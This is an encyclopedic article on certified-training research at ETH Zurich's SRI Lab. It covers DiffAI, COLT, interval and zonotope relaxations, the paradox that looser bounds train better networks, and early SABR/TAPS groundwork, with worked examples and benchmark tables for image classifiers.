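# Certified training at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, from DiffAI to CTBench

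## Provable robustness and the first method, DiffAI (2018–2019)

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a computer program can prove they resist small changes to their inputs. Such a proof covers every change up to a stated size, including those not tried in ordinary testing. Most of the research concerns image classification, where a small change means a slight shift in pixel values. Networks trained this way tend to classify ordinary images less accurately, and researchers still disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable.

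Several of the main certified-training methods come from the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich, led by Martin Vechev. From 2018 onwards, the lab produced DiffAI, COLT, SABR and TAPS, as well as CTBench, which compares such methods. It now focuses mainly on large language models.

### Adversarial examples and the worst-case loss

A classification network scores each class for a given input and outputs the highest-scoring one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a wrong class scores highest. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman et al., 2018) shows a handwritten zero that an undefended network labels as a nine after an attack of strength 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The perturbation radius, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single input value. For colour images, researchers usually state ε as a fraction of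 the pixel range, so ε = 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two steps out of 255.

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, a program that runs after training, proves the answer correct everywhere within the radius. The verifier does this by proving that every margin, the correct class's score minus a rival class's score, stays positive there.

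Training for robustness is a min-max problem. For a network f with weights θ, a loss L, and training inputs x with labels y, the objective is:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)

The inner maximization finds the most damaging change δ to each input, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the network withstands it. Trying every δ is infeasible. Gehr and colleagues count more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ variants of one digit image, even when only its 84 brightest pixels can be made brighter.

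Adversarial training searches for a high-loss input instead of computing the maximum loss. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that raise the loss and moves it back whenever a step leaves the allowed radius. Because the final input is within that radius, its loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it may be far below it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example from a small digit classifier in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. At ε = 0.1, PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts failed to change the classification of an eight, but exhaustive search found a change within the same radius that caused it to be classified as a two.

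A convex relaxation, by contrast, gives a sound bound on the worst-case loss, meaning one that may overestimate it but never underestimates it. The relaxation computes a simple convex shape that contains every output the network's neurons can produce for inputs within the radius, and possibly others that no such input produces. The bound is the highest loss anywhere in this shape. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the shape, no attack within the radius can succeed. A network's true robust accuracy is therefore at least its certified accuracy and at most its adversarial accuracy.

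A verifier that relies on one relaxation is incomplete, because a negative bound on a margin can mean either that the input is unsafe or that the shape is too large. A complete verifier settles every case with a proof or a counterexample, given enough time, but exact verification is NP-complete and scales poorly, as *E-Globe* (2026) notes. The common complete method is branch and bound, which *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes as a search tree. The verifier computes a bound, splits the problem where the bound is inconclusive, and bounds each part again, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. In networks built from ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z, the verifier can split on the sign of z because ReLU is linear on either side of zero. The survey *SoK* (2020) states that the worst-case run time is exponential. It adds that branch and bound can in practice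 handle networks of up to 100,000 neurons within several minutes, if training has specifically favoured certifiability; this condition is the reason to build provability into training.

### Intervals, zonotopes and a small example

Interval bound propagation (IBP), also called the box relaxation, is the relaxation that needs the least computation. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose the ranges entering a layer have a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r. An affine layer, which multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, produces ranges with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because an output is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits, and smallest when these are reversed.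 ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and two neurons, a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2). Its margin is 3.5 − a − b. The sum a + b is 2·x1 if both neurons are active, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is, so it is at most 2. The margin's true minimum is therefore 1.5, which is positive, so the answer is safe. A PGD search that starts at x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0 would report 3.5, because both neurons are off there and the gradient is zero.

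Intervals are too loose to prove robustness for this network. Both sums have centre 0 and radius 2, so a and b each range over [0, 2], a + b may reach 4, and the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. But no input gives both a = 2 and b = 2, because the first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = −1. Intervals miss this because they bound each neuron separately and ignore how the neurons depend on each other.

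A zonotope keeps part of the link. It describes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, c + α1·e1 + … + αm·em, where each e lies in [−1, 1] and different neurons share the same terms. Affine layers act on this description exactly. ReLU needs an approximation when the range [l, u] of its input spans zero. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, derived the zonotope rule with the smallest area in the plane of input and output: with slope λ = u/(u − l), ReLU(z) lies between λz and λ(z − l). On [−2, 2] the slope is 1/2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the limits for both neurons gives

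a + b ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, and the margin is at least 0.5. This is enough for a proof, though the bound is 1 below the true minimum. Branch and bound would close the gap by splitting on the signs of the two sums. Each of the four resulting cases is linear, and a + b never exceeds 2 in any of them, so the bound becomes exactly 1.5.

### From verifying networks to training them

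The lab took these shapes from program analysis. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, is a way to prove properties of a program for a whole set of inputs without running the program on them. Using it requires an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes such as boxes or zonotopes, and an abstract transformer for each operation in the program. An abstract transformer is a rule that takes a shape and returns one containing every result the operation could produce from the points in the first. These rules can be composed, so the rules for single layers give a rule for the whole network.

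AI2 applied the theory to networks that were already trained. Gehr and colleagues used it to prove robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On networks of 1,200 neurons or more, AI2 took a few minutes, while Reluplex, an earlier verifier built on a constraint solver, took hours. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes. The lab's next verifier, DeepZ, replaced AI2's slow general-purpose ReLU rule with the area-minimizing one that Singh and colleagues had derived. Gehr and colleagues also ran AI2 on networks trained with different defences against attacks and found that some were significantly easier to verify than others. How much a verifier can prove therefore depends on how the network was trained, and a training method can aim to make networks easier to verify.

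In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) moved the verifier into the training loop. Their system, DiffAI, encloses the ε-neighbourhood of each training input in a shape, passes the shape through the network with abstract transformers, and computes the loss from the worst margins in the output shape. Because the transformers are sound, this loss is an upper bound on the inner maximum of the min-max objective. The transformers consist of operations such as matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so backpropagation can compute how the bound changes with each weight, and gradient descent can lower it. DiffAI used a hinge loss, which stops penalizing a margin once it is large enough.

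DiffAI's shapes are boxes and hybrid zonotopes. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) writes a neuron in a hybrid zonotope as c + p·β + q1·e1 + … + qm·em. The noise term β is specific to that neuron, as in a box, while all neurons share the e terms. The neuron's range has centre c and radius p + |q1| + … + |qm|. With m = 0 the shape is a plain box, and a larger m gives more precision but takes more computing time.

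For a ReLU neuron whose range spans zero, DiffAI has several transformers. One returns the interval [0, u] and drops the shared terms. Another keeps the shared terms unchanged and enlarges the private term to stay sound. A third chooses between these two according to the neuron's range. All of them take little compute, but on the example network they are looser than DeepZ's transformer.

A network can be trained with one domain and tested with another. A certificate applies to the final weights, however they were trained, and any sound verifier may supply it. Training computes a bound for every image in every pass over the data, which favours boxes because they are quick to compute. Testing happens once, so it can use slower methods such as zonotopes or a complete verifier. The choice of verifier can change the score substantially. On one interval-trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of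 small colour photographs in ten classes, Gowal and colleagues certified 44.1% of the test images at ε = 2/255 with intervals and 50.0% with a near-exact solver.

### What verifiers could prove about DiffAI networks in 2018

Singh and colleagues ran DeepZ on large networks they had trained with a system based on DiffAI. They used the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits.

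| Dataset and network | Hidden units | ε | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

With 100 images, each percentage is uncertain by several points, but the pattern is clear despite this. Nearly all proofs for digits succeeded at a radius of 0.1, but few did at 0.3. For colour photographs, half the proofs failed at a radius of about 1.5/255. Run times rise with the radius because more neurons have ranges that span zero, and each of these adds a noise term to the zonotope. These scores, like the others from 2018 and 2019, are now of historical interest, since *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024)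 later compared certified-training algorithms under common settings.

### Two other routes: a tighter relaxation and a gentler schedule

Wong and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a method with the same aim at the conference where DiffAI appeared. Their paper, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), started from optimization theory. It replaced each ReLU whose input range spans zero with the triangle that encloses its graph. The triangle's upper edge is the same line as in DeepZ's rule, so on the example network the triangle also proves 0.5. Minimizing a margin over all the triangles is a linear program, which is too slow to solve for every training image. But any feasible solution of its dual gives a sound bound, and Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network computes such a solution.

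On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's convolutional network reached 98.2% natural, 95.9% adversarial and 94.2% certified accuracy. An ordinarily trained network had 98.9% natural accuracy but fell to 18.3% under PGD. The loss of natural accuracy was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where it dropped from 90.6% to 78.3%. Computing time was the greater obstacle. To find the ranges of all intermediate neurons, the method needs an extra pass for every input dimension and for every neuron whose range spans zero. Training the MNIST network took about five hours, which Wong and Kolter estimated was two to three orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

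DeepMind's researchers went the opposite way and kept the box. The bound in Gowal and colleagues' method, which gave IBP its name, is the one DiffAI computes with its box domain, and the differences lie in how they trained with it. They used the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, instead of a hinge loss. They also folded the last linear layer into the margin before bounding it, which makes the bound slightly tighter. The loss combines ordinary and worst-case terms:

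κ·L(actual scores) + (1 − κ)·L(worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores use the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. In ablation tests, the gradual increase of ε was necessary, and cross-entropy improved certified accuracy on every dataset and model size.

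With these changes, IBP gave the best results of its time despite being the loosest relaxation. Certified accuracy rose from the previous best of 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at 0.3. The convex method, in a faster version by Wong and colleagues, stayed ahead only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. IBP was also faster than adversarial training and the convex method. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the convex method.

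Gowal and colleagues concluded that tighter relaxations were not necessary, an early form of the finding that looser bounds can train better networks. They attributed this to the effect of training on the weights. Interval bounds are very loose on an arbitrary network, but training on them moves the weights toward values for which the bounds are tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.6% of the images, almost as many as the near-exact solver. This effect is a form of regularization, and the easily bounded networks it produces are less expressive. The loss of accuracy is clearest in their largest experiment, on images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, the IBP network had 6.1% certified and 16.0% natural accuracy, while ordinary training gave 51.2% natural accuracy.

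### DiffAI on deeper networks (2019)

The lab adopted the gradual schedule and turned to deeper networks. Interval errors compound from layer to layer, and in deep networks they can grow exponentially until the numbers overflow. When Mirman and colleagues applied an IBP-style schedule to SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network, training collapsed to 10.2% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the level of chance. They succeeded by picking a random point near each training image and bounding a box around it, starting from zero size and growing to the full radius. This gave 28.5% natural and 20.5% certified accuracy at 8/255.

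Their 2019 system also introduced a small language for combining such losses and schedules, and abstract layers, which leave the network's ordinary output unchanged and alter only the shape that passes through them, for instance by turning private noise terms into shared ones where precision matters most. On ResNet-Tiny, a 12-layer network, one arrangement of abstract layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% but lengthened each pass over the data from 130 to 220 seconds. Under a simpler training schedule, the same layers lowered certified accuracy from 19.6% to 19.2%.

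The largest networks in these experiments were ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, which both have shortcut connections that bypass layers. They trained without abstract layers in their interior, taking 176 and 727 seconds per pass, respectively. The results below are for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

| Network | Neurons | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMed | 6,244 | 43.6% | 24.7% |
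| ConvLargeIBP | 229,576 | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 36.4% | 21.9% |

DenseNet-100 was too large for the hybrid-zonotope verifier, so its certified score comes from boxes alone and may be somewhat too low. It had many times more neurons than any earlier network with a non-trivial share of certified images, but ConvMed, with 6,244 neurons, beat it on both measures. No network in the table reached the 32.0% that IBP had certified at the same radius a few months earlier.

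## COLT, and why tighter bounds trained worse networks (2020–2022)

In 2020, networks that resisted attacks were very hard to certify, and those that could be certified were less accurate. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues measured this gap in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), using a small convolutional network for MNIST. After adversarial training at ε = 0.3, the network had 98.2% natural and 91.0% adversarial accuracy, but the best of five relaxations certified only 11.9% of the test images. Training the same architecture on a relaxation instead raised certified accuracy to 69.8–86.8% but lowered natural accuracy to 92.5–95.9%. Natural accuracy fell much more on colour photographs.

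Balunovic and Vechev's 2020 paper *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), a method that combines the two kinds of training.

### How COLT trains a network

COLT runs a verifier and an attack together during training. The verifier encloses everything a hidden layer can output for inputs within the radius. The attack then searches inside this shape for a latent adversarial example, which is a set of hidden-layer values, not an image, that causes a high loss. Training proceeds in stages:

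1. PGD searches for harmful inputs in the usual way, and training adjusts all the weights.
2. COLT freezes the first layer's weights and computes, for each image, a zonotope that contains all the layer's possible outputs.
3. A PGD search inside the zonotope finds a latent adversarial example, and training adjusts the later layers to classify it correctly.
4. COLT freezes the next layer too, extends the zonotope through it, and repeats the search and the training from there.

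The search must stay inside the zonotope. In a box, PGD can clip each value to its limits, but a zonotope has slanted sides, and moving an outside point to the nearest point inside would be slow. COLT therefore searches over the noise terms instead of the neuron values. Each noise term can be clipped to between −1 and 1, and any values in that range give a point inside the zonotope.

On the example network from the previous section, the zonotope after the ReLU neurons is

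a = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
b = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2

The first two noise terms are x1 and x2, and the ReLU approximations add e3 and e4. The sum a + b is x1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2, so the search raises x1, e3 and e4 to 1. This gives a + b = 3 and a margin of 0.5, for instance at a = b = 1.5. No real input gives more than a + b = 2, so the last layer trains against a point that can never occur. But if the last layer classifies every point in the zonotope correctly, a zonotope verifier can certify it. The latent search also doesn't get stuck at x1 = −0.5 and x2 = 0, as PGD did, because the zonotope has a slope of 1/2 even where both neurons are off.

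Freezing the early layers keeps the optimization simple. The zonotope no longer depends on the weights in training, so the later layers undergo ordinary adversarial training on hidden values. The drawback is that they cannot repair a loose zonotope they receive. COLT therefore adds a regularization term for the layer it will freeze next, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, explain:

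ρ · Σ max(0, −l) · max(0, u)

For a neuron whose input range [l, u] spans zero, the product is the area of the zonotope's ReLU approximation, which is 4 for each neuron in the example. For any other neuron the area is zero, because ReLU is linear over its input range and the zonotope is exact. The term therefore pushes input ranges away from zero.

COLT is also hard to tune because each stage has its own penalty strength, learning rate and training radius, which is 1.05 to 1.512 times the radius to be certified. Training takes a lot of computation because finding a neuron's range means adding up the absolute coefficients of all its noise terms. COLT saves time by estimating this sum from random projections, but the estimates are not sound bounds, so a separate verifier has to produce the proof after training.

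In the experiments in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020), the search easily found strong latent adversarial examples when the relaxation was loose, and these examples lay far from the relaxation's boundary. Lowering the loss on them therefore does not guarantee a tighter relaxation, so COLT relies on regularization to tighten it.

Balunovic and Vechev (2020) released code that certifies the finished networks with Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. It can treat a neuron's on or off state as a yes-or-no variable, which removes the relaxation error for that neuron. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

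### Results on CIFAR-10

De Palma and colleagues later retrained COLT and certified the networks with a newer branch-and-bound verifier. They compared COLT with their own method, IBP-R, and with published results for CROWN-IBP, the strongest competitor at 2/255 when COLT appeared.

| Radius | Method | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT, as published | 78.4% | 60.5% |
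| 2/255 | COLT, retrained | 78.4% | 61.9% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | COLT, as published | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| 8/255 | COLT, retrained | 51.9% | 28.7% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 54.5% | 30.5% |

At 2/255, COLT beat CROWN-IBP by more than six points in both natural and certified accuracy, using a network of 2.1 million parameters against CROWN-IBP's 17.2 million. At 8/255, it was behind on both. De Palma and colleagues suspected that network size explained part of the deficit at the larger radius. But in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues trained COLT's small architecture with plain intervals and reached 31.0% certified accuracy at 8/255, more than COLT. Natural accuracy was only 42.2%, however, so COLT still offered a different tradeoff between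 natural and certified accuracy.

The original COLT code needed about 48 hours on one GPU to train the 2/255 network and 12 hours for the 8/255 network. De Palma and colleagues rewrote it in a faster framework and cut this to 8.5 and 2.9 hours. IBP-R took 2.6 and 1.6 hours. It trains all layers at once, runs PGD on inputs over a region 1.6 to 2.1 times the target radius, and uses intervals to compute a penalty on the neurons' ranges, much like COLT's. Since IBP-R matched COLT at 2/255 with the wider attack region and this penalty, the zonotopes and the layer-by-layer search do not seem essential to COLT's result there.

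### The paradox

Zonotopes are usually much tighter than intervals, yet interval training certified more images at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues had seen the same pattern with IBP in 2018.

In principle, training with a tighter relaxation should give certified accuracy at least as high as training with a looser one. Jovanović and colleagues give a short proof for any relaxation that is tighter than another on every network. With the weights that maximize certified accuracy under the looser relaxation, the tighter one certifies at least as many inputs, and its own best weights do at least as well. If training with the tighter relaxation gives a worse result, gradient descent must have failed to find its best weights.

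To study the failure, the four researchers trained networks with five relaxations, using the same relaxation for training and certification:

- **IBP** uses intervals throughout.
- **hBox** is a form of DiffAI's hybrid zonotope. It gives a neuron the interval [0, u] if its range spans zero, and otherwise keeps its exact relation to other neurons.
- **DeepZ** uses the area-minimizing zonotope rule.
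- **CROWN** has the same upper line as DeepZ, but takes either 0 or z as the lower line, depending on whether l or u is further from zero.
- **CROWN-IBP (R)** computes the ranges of hidden neurons with intervals and only the final bound with CROWN.

They measured each relaxation's tightness by using it to certify an ordinarily trained MNIST network at 100 radii. The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

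| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% | Out of memory |

IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave the best result in both columns. Its margin on MNIST is somewhat inflated because its score is the best of ten random seeds, while the other relaxations had one run each. IBP averaged 86.1% on this network, still clearly ahead. On a fully connected MNIST network, though, it averaged 70.7%, about the same as the single CROWN-IBP (R) run at 70.5%.

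The paradox also depends on the radius. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, DeepZ training beat IBP on the fully connected network (92.5% to 89.5%) and slightly on the convolutional one (94.9% to 94.6%). On the fully connected network, DeepZ still led at 0.2 but trailed by ten points at 0.3. COLT fits the same pattern, since it succeeded at 2/255 but did less well at 8/255.

### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues proposed that two properties of a relaxation matter besides tightness. The first is continuity, which means that the output bounds never jump when the weights change gradually. Gradient descent has trouble with jumps because the gradient on one side carries no information about the other.

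Their example for hBox has one input x in [−1, 1] and two identical neurons, both computing ReLU(x + w). The output is the difference between the neurons, which is always 0. While w is below 1, the neurons' input ranges span zero, and hBox treats the neurons as unrelated. Its lower bound on the difference is then −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the input ranges no longer span zero, hBox captures that the neurons are identical, and the bound jumps to 0. Just before the jump, following the gradient to improve the bound lowers w, which leads away from the better solution.

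CROWN's approximation jumps when it switches between its two lower lines, while those of IBP and DeepZ are always continuous. In DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero, so the approximation meets the exact rule on either side without a jump.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, whose bounds consist of straight pieces. DeepZ and CROWN divide by u − l at each ReLU neuron, and both u and l depend on the weights. Every further layer combines many such fractions, so the degree can reach

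2 · 3^B · M^(B+1)

for layers of M neurons, where B is the number of ReLU-and-affine blocks after the first. With three affine layers, B = 1, and M = 100 gives a degree of up to 60,000. This is a worst case, and the formula ignores the size of the coefficients, but curves of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Both problems appeared on a real five-layer MNIST network. When its weights were moved along the gradient, the bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) jumped, but those from IBP and DeepZ did not. During training, hBox's bounds jumped often at first and less often later, as more neurons' ranges moved away from zero. DeepZ was highly sensitive from very early in training.

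These observations match the ranking of the relaxations but do not prove that jumps or sensitivity cause the bad results. A more controlled experiment compared deliberately worsened versions of IBP. One widened every interval by a constant ω on each side before each ReLU layer. Others widened the intervals by less, which made them tighter, but introduced jumps. On MNIST with ω = 2, the version without jumps certified 73.4% of the images. The version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, but one with a hundred times as many certified 68.0%, and one with a thousand times as many fell to chance level. Frequent jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tightness. The experiment does not isolate the effect of sensitivity, for which the evidence is weaker.

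Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations. Holding CROWN's lower line constant removed the jumps caused by switching but introduced new ones elsewhere, and a version without any jumps was much looser. None of the modified relaxations trained better networks than IBP.

### Why CROWN-IBP is a partial exception

CROWN-IBP, a training schedule by Huan Zhang and colleagues, starts with the loss from the CROWN-IBP (R) relaxation and gradually replaces it with the plain interval loss as the perturbation radius grows. Intervals are extremely loose on an untrained network, so the tighter bound gives a more useful training signal at the start. By the end, the network trains only on the interval loss, which is continuous and has low sensitivity.

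CROWN-IBP avoids the paradox partly by abandoning the tighter bound during training. On the fully connected MNIST network at 0.3, the full schedule certified 77.9% of the images, against 74.0% for IBP and 70.5% for CROWN-IBP (R) used throughout. On the convolutional network, the schedule certified 86.6%, almost the same as IBP's 86.8%, while CROWN-IBP (R) certified 75.4%.

### How interval training changes the weights

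IBP is easy to optimize because of its smoothness. Its loose bounds can certify many answers because the network's weights adapt to them, as Gowal and colleagues had argued. When Jovanović and colleagues certified an IBP-trained, fully connected MNIST network at a perturbation radius of 0.3, they could prove 74.0% of its answers robust with interval bounds but only 25.5% with DeepZ. For a network trained with CROWN, they could prove none with interval bounds.

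Mao and colleagues quantified this adaptation with propagation tightness. It is the width of the smallest box that contains all the network's outputs, divided by the width of the box that intervals compute. A value of 1 means that intervals are exact, and a value near 0 means that they are almost useless. For a network of two linear layers and input radius ε, the two half-widths are

|W2·W1|ε and |W2|·|W1|ε

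Positive and negative contributions can cancel in the calculation of the smallest box, but interval propagation takes their absolute values before adding them. In the example network, both neurons are active near x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, where the margin is 3.5 − 2·x1. Within a small radius ε, the margin changes by at most 2ε. The interval bound is 4ε because it adds the two paths from x2 to the margin, which actually cancel, so the tightness is 2ε/4ε = 0.5.

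In a two-layer linear network, intervals are exact for every input box only if, for each input-output pair, all nonzero contributions through the hidden neurons have the same sign, so that none cancel. This severely restricts what the network can express. If no weights are zero, the combined matrix W2·W1 of a network with ten inputs and ten outputs has 100 entries, but the signs of only 19 can be chosen freely.

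Randomly initialized networks are far from meeting this condition. Their expected tightness falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, and exponentially with depth. For two linear layers with 500 hidden neurons, it is about 0.056. Mao and colleagues proved that lowering the extra loss from the perturbation does not reduce tightness, and generally increases it. The theorem covers deep linear networks with bounded inputs and the same tightness for every input–output pair. It also assumes that when the weights change, the exact bounds change proportionally less than the interval bounds, by a specified factor.

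Real networks are not linear, so the researchers measured tightness around individual CIFAR-10 images on small convolutional networks.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 0.057 | 51.7% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises. COLT's networks are only slightly tighter than those from adversarial training, yet at 2/255 COLT certified far more images than IBP. A network therefore does not need high tightness to be certified if the verifier is strong.

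Regularization also explains why the radius matters. In experiments on a three-layer network, IBP's regularization lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, where it made more answers wrong than it made provable. From 0.01 upwards, the gain in provable answers was larger than the loss of correct ones. For comparison, 2/255 is about 0.008 and 8/255 about 0.031. The same regularization favours wide networks over deep ones. Accuracy under IBP training peaked at seven layers, but kept rising as the layers became wider, with diminishing gains.

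### What intervals can represent

IBP's accuracy loss might come from training or from a basic limit of intervals. In 2020 Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain and any error tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that match the function's true range, within that tolerance, on every box in the domain. The theorem does not limit the network's size or show that training would find it.

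Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved, in Mao and colleagues' summary, that interval bounds cannot be exact, however, for functions with points of non-invertibility. A simple example is |x|, which turns around at zero. The obvious network for it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1] each neuron ranges over [0, 1], so intervals give [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1]. Mirman and colleagues also showed that for any network classifying three points, there is a valid robustness specification that intervals cannot prove. This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, which fixes the function and the tolerance before choosing the network. Here the network is fixed first, so one can choose a specification that intervals cannot prove because of the network's remaining error.

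In 2024 Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that tighter relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of one variable than intervals do. But for some convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of several variables, even the triangle relaxation in Wong and Kolter's method, the tightest that treats neurons one at a time, cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes them.

### Smoothing the loss

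If jumps and sensitivity are what hold tighter relaxations back, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests this idea. The method replaces the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_smooth(θ) = average of L(θ + σz)

where z is random noise from a normal distribution and σ sets how far the average reaches. In the hBox example, the bound jumps from −2 to 0 at w = 1. Averaging turns the jump into a gradual rise, because weights just below 1 already have some noisy neighbours on the better side. The gradient can then lead across.

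The paper proves that such smoothing can reduce the discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity of the loss, and tests two algorithms for computing it. PGPE uses only loss values at randomly changed weights, so it also works with relaxations that have no gradient. RGS needs gradients but is much more efficient. Combined with tight relaxations, these algorithms beat the best existing methods in many settings when all methods used the same network architecture. This supports the view that much of the paradox comes from optimization. SABR and TAPS, the lab's other approach to the paradox, keep intervals but don't require the training loss to be a sound bound.

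## SABR and TAPS, which train on approximate bounds (2022–2024)

A training loss does not have to be a sound bound on the worst-case loss, because a sound verifier issues the certificate after training. If the loss misses the worst case, the verifier may certify fewer images, but it will not issue a false certificate. COLT already relied on this, since its latent attack could miss the worst point in the zonotope. SABR and TAPS apply the idea to interval training so that it sacrifices less accuracy. A faster recipe for interval training and verifiers strong enough for networks with loose interval bounds made both methods practical.

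### Faster interval training and stronger verifiers

Interval training used to take 2,000 to 3,200 passes over CIFAR-10, because the bounds were enormous at the start and the perturbation radius had to grow slowly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced part of the problem to the initial weights. From one layer to the next, the average interval width changes by a factor of

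(n/2) · E|w|

where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|w| is the average absolute weight. The factor 1/2 comes from ReLU. A common default, Xavier initialization, makes the whole expression √n/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes it exactly 1.

Interval training also favours neurons that are off for every input in the region, because their output has zero width. If too many neurons are off, the network loses capacity. Shi and colleagues therefore put batch normalization, which recentres and rescales a layer's values, after every layer. During the warm-up they added two penalties, one on widening intervals and one on an imbalance between neurons that are always on and those that are always off. With 160 passes, their best network reached 35.0% certified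 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a twentieth to a sixtieth of the computation that earlier training needed. Batch normalization contributed most, raising average certified accuracy from 30.6% to 33.0%. Adding the new initialization and the penalties together raised it to 34.4%, but adding the initialization alone lowered it slightly, to 32.4%.

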